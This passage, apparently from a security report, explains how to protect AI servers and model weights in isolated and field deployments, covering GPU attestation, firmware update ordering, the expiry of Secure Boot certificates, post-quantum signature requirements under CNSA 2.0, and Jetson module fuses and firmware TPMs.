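In the local verification design NVIDIA describes, one program both collects and verifies the GPU's evidence, so both jobs may run on the server being checked. An intruder who controls that server can replace the program with one that always reports success. If the program runs inside a confidential VM, the processor's evidence can at least show which program ran, as long as another machine checks that evidence. If the server is an ordinary one, the verifier should run on separate hardware, and the server should only send it evidence.

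The verifier's own server needs secure boot, a TPM and a short list of approved software. Its key for signing verdicts can be sealed to its measured state, so that an altered verifier can't sign anything the key broker would accept. For an independent check, an auditor can keep a small computer in a safe, with its own copy of the verifier's reference values. The auditor uses it to send the verifier a nonce and check the TPM quote that comes back. Some machine has to be trusted without being checked by another, and the auditor's computer is a good choice because it is simple and few people can touch it.

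A quote would not reveal a bad policy if the measurements leave the policy out. The owner can test the policy with saved evidence, because NVIDIA's command-line tool accepts evidence from a file. Staff can keep one good sample and several bad ones, such as one with a changed measurement and one with a broken signature, and run them all with their recorded nonces after each import. If a bad sample passes, somebody has loosened the policy or made a mistake, and the broker should release no keys until staff know which.

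### Diagnostics and returned parts

When a server fails, the vendor usually asks for logs and then for the broken part, and both can carry information out of a classified enclave. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to approve and monitor remote maintenance and diagnostics. Before a component leaves for repair, the organisation must also approve its removal and remove specified information from it. US agencies also apply these controls to national security systems.

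Automatic fault reports to the vendor cannot work on an air-gapped network, and staff should turn them off so that none are sent if someone connects a cable wrongly. A person can instead review the log and take out of the enclave only the few lines the vendor needs. Staff should handle attestation records with the same care, because they contain chip identities and software versions.

Drives are the obvious parts to keep, since they may hold the weights, but a BMC's flash can also hold account details and event logs, and a DPU has its own storage. A broken part may not respond to an erase command, in which case the site has to keep or destroy it. The purchase contract should therefore specify which failed parts the vendor will replace without getting them back.

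A part that leaves the site still contains its signing key, and the vendor's certificate for that key is still valid. The site should remove the part from its approved list before releasing it. Otherwise, evidence from a discarded GPU could pass as evidence from one inside the site.

On-site repairs can also interfere with attestation. NVIDIA warns that one diagnostic for its Hopper GPUs permanently disables faulty memory channels by blowing fuses, which changes the measurements. The GPU still works normally, but it may fail attestation with drivers older than r550.127.05. An isolated site is more likely than most to run such an old driver, and its staff could mistake a repaired GPU for a tampered one.

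## Updates, expiring certificates and field hardware

A server that passed every check on delivery may fail one three years later, even if nobody has tampered with it, because the vendor has withdrawn its firmware version or a certificate it relies on has expired. It may also keep passing but become less safe as attackers learn of flaws in its approved firmware. Staff at an isolated site have to deal with these problems by hand and in the right order.

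### One firmware update at an isolated site

Suppose a site has 40 identical GPU servers whose BMCs run firmware version 7, and the vendor releases version 8 to fix a serious flaw.

1. **Import.** Staff bring in the firmware, its release notes and its reference values in one bundle, check the signatures and read the notes.
2. **Test.** They install version 8 on a spare server with the same cards. They run the model on it and restart it several times, at least once with the mains power off, because an ordinary restart leaves the BMC running.
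3. **Compare.** They collect evidence from the spare server and check it against the vendor's reference values. If the two differ, they find out why before going on.
4. **Approve.** They add version 8's values to the verifier and keep version 7's. If the update changes a register that protects a disk key, they also change the rule for that key.
5. **Install in stages.** They update one working server, then four, then the other 35 in small groups, so that the rest can carry the load.
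6. **Attest again.** After each restart, the verifier sends a fresh nonce and requires version 8 from that server.
7. **Close.** Once all 40 servers have run well for a set period, staff remove version 7 from the approved list and raise the version floor.

Step 6 has to name the version because the verifier accepts both versions during the rollout. If an update failed without an error message, the server would still run version 7 and still pass.

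If update bundles arrive every 30 days, review takes two days, testing five and installation ten, the last server may keep a flaw for up to 47 days after the vendor releases the fix. Sending an extra bundle for a critical flaw removes most of the 30-day wait.

The same steps in a different order can disable servers that have nothing wrong with them.

| Mistake | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Installing version 8 before approving its values | Each updated server fails attestation and gets no model key | Correct the list at the verifier |
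| Removing version 7's values at the start | Every server still waiting for its update fails | Correct the list at the verifier |
| Changing a sealed register without changing the rule | The server can't open its own disk | Enter a recovery key on each server |
| Forbidding an old bootloader before installing the new one | The server refuses to start | Change settings at each server's firmware menu |
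| Raising the version floor before the trial ends | Nobody can return to version 7 | Wait for version 9, or replace the part |

Staff can undo the first two mistakes in minutes but may not be able to undo the last at all, so the irreversible steps belong at the end. It also helps to leave the verifier and the key broker until the GPU servers are finished, because a failure in either would stop every server that needs a key.

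### Microsoft's 2011 certificates

The largest recent test of this ordering was the expiry of Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates during 2026. Most servers have shipped with these certificates in their key stores. Notebookcheck gives the expiry dates from a list Dell published.

| 2011 certificate | Expiry date | What it approves | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEK CA | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | KEK CA 2023 |
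| UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | Shim, and start-up code on add-in cards | UEFI CA 2023 and Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 |
| Windows Production PCA | 19 October 2026 | The Windows bootloader | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

Machines kept working after the old certificates expired. Microsoft (2026) said that a device without the new certificates would still start normally and install standard Windows updates. UEFI firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature because it can't rely on the machine's clock, so a bootloader that Microsoft signed in 2020 still starts.

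A server that lacks the 2023 KEK certificate will reject any later forbidden-list update that Microsoft signs only with the new key. If researchers find a vulnerability in a signed bootloader in 2027, the server may go on accepting that bootloader, and its Secure Boot status will look the same. It will also reject a new Shim that has only a 2023 signature. Repairs could run into a similar problem, because a replacement network card might have start-up code with only the new signature. An old server would probably still start, but without that code it could not boot over the network through the card.

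On Windows, administrators can start the change with a setting on the machine itself. According to Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates*, a task that runs every 12 hours then adds the new Windows certificate to the allowed list. If the list contains the 2011 UEFI CA, the task next adds that certificate's two replacements. Staff at an isolated site have to import the Windows update that supplies the certificates and configure each machine themselves.

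Dell's *PowerEdge* guidance covers physical machines running Windows Server and leaves most of the work to Windows. The owner of a Linux GPU server needs instructions from the Linux distributor and firmware from the server manufacturer. Eclypsium reports that manufacturers' coverage is uneven, which matters because the manufacturer normally holds the platform key that must sign the new KEK certificate.

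Eclypsium also describes how a careful administrator could stop a Linux server from starting, by removing the 2011 certificate before the distributor has issued a Shim with the 2023 signature. A safe order for one server is to

- add the 2023 certificates and leave the old ones in place,
- approve the new value of PCR 7, which records the lists,
- restart and attest,
- install the new Shim, and restart again.

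Removing the 2011 certificates can wait until nothing on the machine needs them.

Each virtual machine that uses Secure Boot also has its own virtual firmware and lists, so updating the host doesn't update them. Eclypsium notes that without Windows Update, staff have to change each virtual machine manually. If the 40 servers run four such virtual machines each, the site has 200 sets of certificates to change, including the servers' own.

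Replacing the 2011 UEFI CA has one security advantage. Microsoft used it to sign both bootloaders and code for add-in cards, but now has a separate certificate for each. An owner who signs the Linux bootloader with their own key can therefore keep the certificate for card code and leave out the one for third-party bootloaders.

### Signatures that a quantum computer could forge

Replacing a signature algorithm is harder than renewing an expiring certificate. All six signers on NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray, including the TPM, use ECDSA P-384, an elliptic-curve algorithm. A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate an ECDSA private key from the public one. Nobody knows when such a computer will exist, and NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) says that expert estimates disagree significantly.

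Someone who could do this to a vendor's firmware key could sign malware that passes every secure boot check. With a vendor's root attestation key, they could certify devices that don't exist, and with one GPU's key, they could forge that GPU's evidence. Unlike the TEE.fail attack, none of this would require opening a server.

CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of replacement algorithms for national security systems, allows ML-DSA-87 signatures for any purpose, but LMS and a similar scheme, XMSS, only for signing software and firmware. The LMS sizes below are for a key that can make 1,024 signatures with the NSA's recommended hash and the most compact encoding.

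| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Permitted by CNSA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 97 bytes | 96 bytes | No |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | For any signature |
| LMS | 48 bytes | 900 bytes | For firmware and software |

An ML-DSA-87 signature is 48 times as long as a P-384 signature. That hardly matters in a firmware file of many megabytes, but attestation uses many signatures. An NVIDIA GPU's report comes with a chain of five certificates, so the verifier receives six signatures and five public keys. With P-384 these take 6 × 96 + 5 × 97 = 1,061 bytes. With ML-DSA-87 they would take 6 × 4,627 + 5 × 2,592 = 40,722 bytes. An ordinary network would carry either set almost instantly. A slow management bus inside a server, at 100,000 bits per second, would need less than a tenth of a second for the P-384 set and at least 3.3 seconds for the ML-DSA-87 set. The device also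 needs enough memory to build the messages.

LMS is smaller because it relies only on hashes, but the signer has to keep count of the signatures it has made. An LMS key is a set of one-time keys. The signer hashes their public halves together in pairs until one hash remains, and that hash is the core of the public key. Each signature uses up a one-time key and reveals part of its secret. If the signer uses the same key twice, the two signatures together reveal more, and an attacker may be able to forge a third. A vendor that signs four releases a month would take 21 years to use up 1,024 signatures. The danger is restoring the signing machine from a backup made before the latest signatures, because it could then reuse their keys. NSA therefore advises keeping the count in dedicated hardware.

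That limit also makes LMS a poor choice for attestation, where a device may sign a report every few minutes.

### The CNSA 2.0 dates

These rules cover most systems of the US defence department and the intelligence agencies, according to Stern's presentation *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (2026). They would normally cover a classified enclave. The three general dates below come from the NSA's FAQ. The other two come from atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, which reports on the rules of NIAP, the US body that oversees security evaluations of commercial products for these systems.

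| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must comply with CNSA 2.0 |
| 1 January 2028 | NIAP stops accepting products for evaluation unless all their cryptography complies |
| 1 January 2029 | NIAP stops adding non-compliant products to its list |
| 31 December 2030 | Owners must have phased out equipment that can't support CNSA 2.0 |
| 31 December 2031 | Systems must use CNSA 2.0 |

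Each of the NSA's three dates applies "unless otherwise noted". Firmware signing had an earlier target. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) quotes an instruction to prefer the new signatures where available by 2025 and use only those by 2030.

The first two rows of the table leave a gap in 2027. NIAP will still evaluate products that meet only the older CNSA 1.0, which permits P-384, although purchases will generally have to meet CNSA 2.0. A listed product could therefore still have firmware with a CNSA 1.0 signature. Stern said that by the end of 2026, every set of requirements the NSA writes for these evaluations would include at least quantum-resistant updates. A contract that specifies the algorithms for firmware signatures, attestation signatures and hashing on each device would make disputes less likely.

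CNSA 2.0 generally calls for SHA-384 or SHA-512, so a TPM policy that relies on SHA-256 registers would have to change. NVIDIA's switch tray already uses SHA-384.

### Support in standards and in products

The standards are ahead of the hardware. SPDM gained ML-DSA only in version 1.4, which is newer than the version in the NVIDIA networking devices described earlier. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) explains that a device can hold a separate bank of certificates for each signature scheme, with up to eight chains in each. The device can't negotiate both an old and a new signature in one exchange, so the verifier has to choose one.

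A data sheet that lists SPDM 1.4 does not establish that a device meets the NSA's requirements, because that version also permits smaller forms of ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, neither of which the NSA accepts. Support for CNSA 2.0 may also not extend to attestation. According to Tolly's *Reports & Publications*, a recent storage adapter, the Emulex SecureHBA, supports CNSA 2.0 but attests with SPDM 1.2.0, which predates the new signatures.

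Trusted Computing Group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026) announced version 1.85 of the TPM specification in March. This version lets attestation keys use ML-DSA and endorsement keys use ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant way to set up a shared secret. The group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* names a separate document, PC Client profile 1.07, as the minimum buyers should ask for. The profile allows the larger messages between the TPM and the host that the new keys and signatures need.

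In some servers, the change has started with the management controller. HPE says that it signs updates for iLO 7, the BMC in its ProLiant Gen12 servers, with a CNSA 2.0 algorithm, and that the chip can check similar signatures on other firmware. That claim doesn't cover the GPUs in such a server, and an AI server meets the requirement only when all its suppliers do.

### Keys that can't change

An operator can update most cryptographic software, but not the ROM code that starts a chip. BlueField's fuses store only a hash of the public key, so the chip can check an ML-DSA key against them despite the key's length. But if its ROM contains only RSA and elliptic-curve routines, the chip can't use that key to verify a signature.

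Adding a quantum-resistant check to the second stage doesn't help, because an attacker who can forge the first stage's signature can replace that stage with one that checks nothing. This is why the NSA's FAQ says firmware-signing algorithms are often fixed for the life of a system and moving to quantum-resistant ones may require new hardware. Ounsworth (2025) suggested calling this problem "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" in the forum discussion *Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

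Two designs can postpone a replacement. A separate root-of-trust chip that holds the other chips in reset may accept new algorithms, if its maker planned for that. A switch that physically blocks writes to the flash keeps forged firmware out while it is closed, but someone must visit the machine for every update.

Attestation keys have a similar problem. A GPU might be able to generate an ML-DSA key from a secret it already holds, but the vendor would then have to certify the new key. The GPU can prove its identity to the vendor only with its old key, so the vendor has to issue the new certificate while the old signature scheme is still secure.

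In Stern's comparison, converting part of a fleet helps encryption more than authentication. If 99 per cent of devices can encrypt in the new way, about 98 per cent of connections are safe, because both ends have to be ready (0.99 × 0.99). Authentication doesn't improve in proportion, because as long as a verifier accepts P-384 from anybody, an attacker who can forge P-384 can pose as an old machine. A site can limit this by accepting P-384 only from named old machines and giving those machines only keys whose loss would do little harm. The protection is complete when the verifier stops accepting P-384 altogether.

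### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA told owners and vendors of national security systems to accelerate the transition to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that buying equipment without this protection "could create persistent vulnerabilities and require costly hardware replacement". The agency singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust. Its instructions include making an inventory of everything that depends on public-key cryptography, including firmware checks, and a plan for replacing hardware, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Systems that cannot be fixed immediately should be isolated and monitored, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies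 to strengthen defenses*.

A separate government statement on the same day said that recent advances in AI posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography.

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic gave part of the reason for the government's concern. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Press reports had linked the NSA's call to Anthropic's research on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, but the companies said the call and the research were unrelated. Both plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

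An owner of NVIDIA hardware can't tell from this whether P-384 is among the affected algorithms. Either way, a server ordered now may run into the 2030s, so its roots of trust should accept quantum-resistant signatures from the start.

Isolation protects older machines less than it may seem to, because if somebody could forge a vendor's signature, malicious firmware would pass the signature check at the import station and enter with an ordinary update. Staff can compare the file's hash with a copy from a second source, as they do for root certificates. The site can also sign its own import lists with LMS or ML-DSA today, because it controls the machines at both ends.

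### Vehicles, ships and unattended cabinets

A classified data centre has guards, steady power and technicians. An AI system may also run in a vehicle, on a ship, at a forward base or in a roadside cabinet, and several of the defences described so far depend on things these places lack.

A ship may have a narrow satellite link for an hour a day and none at all for three weeks, so its computers can't depend on getting approval from a distant verifier after each restart. The link can still carry small files, such as a signed list of withdrawn firmware versions, which may take a few kilobytes. Firmware packages and new models can wait until the ship is in port.

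Someone who captures or steals a whole unit has unlimited time to attach probes. A start-up PIN for the TPM helps on a crewed vehicle, where someone can enter it. An unattended cabinet has to restart by itself after a power cut, so it must either unlock its own disk, which it would also do after being stolen, or wait for a key from elsewhere and stay down until the link returns. The owner has to decide whether theft of the data or downtime is worse. A cabinet that holds a valuable model should probably wait for the key.

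A switch that erases the keys when the case is opened gives a thief less time to extract them, but vibration or a routine repair may also trigger it. The owner should then be able to reload the keys from a copy kept elsewhere.

Field sites have few staff, so the person nearest the computer may be a driver or a signaller with no training in firmware. They need a short instruction, such as "Switch to the second computer and send the first one back", rather than a message such as "PCR 4 mismatch". It is often safer to bring the computer to a depot, or swap it for one that has already passed its checks, than to update it in the field.

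Field hardware also has limited power. Jetson Orin modules, NVIDIA's small AI computers for robots and vehicles, run on roughly 7 to 60 watts. The kind of DPU that runs Argus can use more than that on its own, so a field unit rarely has separate hardware to monitor its memory. Crews also switch equipment off to save batteries, and each restart requires another check.

Field units often contain old parts, and a camera, radio or drive designed ten years ago can't answer an SPDM request. If the host loads the part's firmware at every start, IMA can record the firmware file. Otherwise the owner can block the part's direct access to memory, encrypt all data that passes through it, and read out its flash during depot visits.

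### A Jetson module's fuses and firmware TPM

Owners have to do more of the work of securing a Jetson module than a data-centre GPU. NVIDIA burns the hash of its own key into BlueField's fuses, but on a Jetson module the owner, or the company that builds the unit, chooses the key. Until someone burns the fuses, secure boot is off, and anyone with a cable can put the module into recovery mode and install their own software.

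Once its fuses are burned, an Orin module checks its boot stages much as BlueField does, but with the owner's key. A small secure operating system starts in TrustZone, a protected mode of the Arm processor whose memory ordinary Linux can't read. The UEFI firmware then checks the Linux start-up files against lists that the owner can fill with their own certificates, so the module doesn't have to depend on Microsoft's certificates.

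Other fuses hold secret keys from which the module derives its storage encryption keys, so a thief who moves the drive to another module can't read it.

A firmware TPM can run as a program inside the secure operating system. It offers registers, quotes and sealing like a separate chip, without the extra cost or power draw. But it is part of the software it helps to attest. The earliest boot stages run before it starts, so they have to keep their measurements and hand them over later. If an attacker could replace one of those stages, the replacement could hand over false measurements or load an altered TPM that signs anything. Burned fuses prevent this. If the fuses are unburned, a firmware TPM gives a remote verifier almost no assurance, even though its quotes look normal.

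The owner or the builder also needs to certify the firmware TPM's endorsement key, ideally in a secure room before delivery, because a verifier won't recognise the key until it is certified. The owner should check where the TPM stores its counters. A TPM chip keeps them internally, but a firmware TPM may keep them in the module's ordinary flash. Unless the hardware detects an old copy, a thief could save the contents of that flash, try a few PINs, and restore the saved copy to reset the counter and get more attempts.

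A module with the wrong hash in its fuses is permanently useless. If the owner loses the private key, nobody can sign new boot firmware for any unit that depends on it. The Orin generation has space for more than one key hash, so an owner who burns spare hashes before deployment can retire a leaked key later and may avoid having to recall every unit.

A firmware TPM can gain quantum-resistant signatures in an update, but the ROM can't. wolfSSL's *Full Release Overview* describes a firmware TPM for embedded boards that already supports ML-DSA and ML-KEM. If the ROM accepts only older signatures, the unit could produce ML-DSA evidence from a TPM whose startup relied on a signature that somebody might forge. Before ordering modules for a vehicle with a 20-year life, a buyer should ask which signatures the ROM accepts.

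### Checking a unit that can't call home

An isolated unit can check itself, carry a verifier with it, or work on permission that runs out.

| Method | Needs a link | How an attacker defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check, such as a key sealed to approved software | No | Taking the whole unit, or exploiting a flaw in the approved software |
| A verifier carried with the unit | Only a local one | Taking the unit and the verifier together |
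| Time-limited credential | At each renewal | Acting before it expires, or rewinding the clock that enforces it |

A self-check costs nothing to run and survives any outage, so every unit should have one, despite the limits of sealing described earlier.

A carried verifier can be a small computer that holds the approved measurements and a list of chip identities. A ship with 12 AI computers could have two verifiers, one in use and one in a safe. They check each computer after a restart and release its model key. On a vehicle, the crew should take the verifier with them when they leave, because if it is bolted to the same rack as the computers, a thief can take both. Staff also have to update the verifier whenever they update the computers, in the order described above, or it will reject the updated computers at sea.

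With a time-limited credential, the unit attests to its base when it has a link and receives a certificate or key valid for, say, 14 days. If the owner learns that the unit has been stolen, the base stops renewing the credential. The credential has to last longer than the longest gap between contacts, but a thief may be able to use the unit until it expires. Suppose a ship is normally in contact every 10 days but sometimes goes 25 days without a link. A 14-day credential would leave it without its model for the last 11 days of that gap. A 30-day credential would avoid this but give a thief up to 30 days of use.

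The owner can avoid choosing between those two by issuing short-lived credentials and a few signed extensions. Each extension is valid for seven days on one named unit, and an officer keeps them in a safe. Two would cover the ship from day 14 to day 28.

The strength of the limit depends on which machine enforces it. If the credential admits the unit to a network, other machines check the date against their own clocks, which the thief can't change, but if it unlocks a model on the unit itself, the thief controls the clock. A TPM can help because software can move its elapsed-time counter forward but not back, and the TPM can refuse to release a key once the counter passes a chosen value. The counter runs only while the TPM has power, so it limits powered-on time rather than calendar time. A 336-hour limit lasts 14 days on a unit that is always on, but a thief who switches the unit off can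 use the remaining hours months later.

Certificate expiry does not recover anything a thief has already copied. On a Jetson module, the CPU and GPU share one memory, and an intruder with full control of Linux can read the weights as soon as the model loads. A unit that might be stolen or captured should therefore carry a smaller model, or one whose loss the owner could accept.
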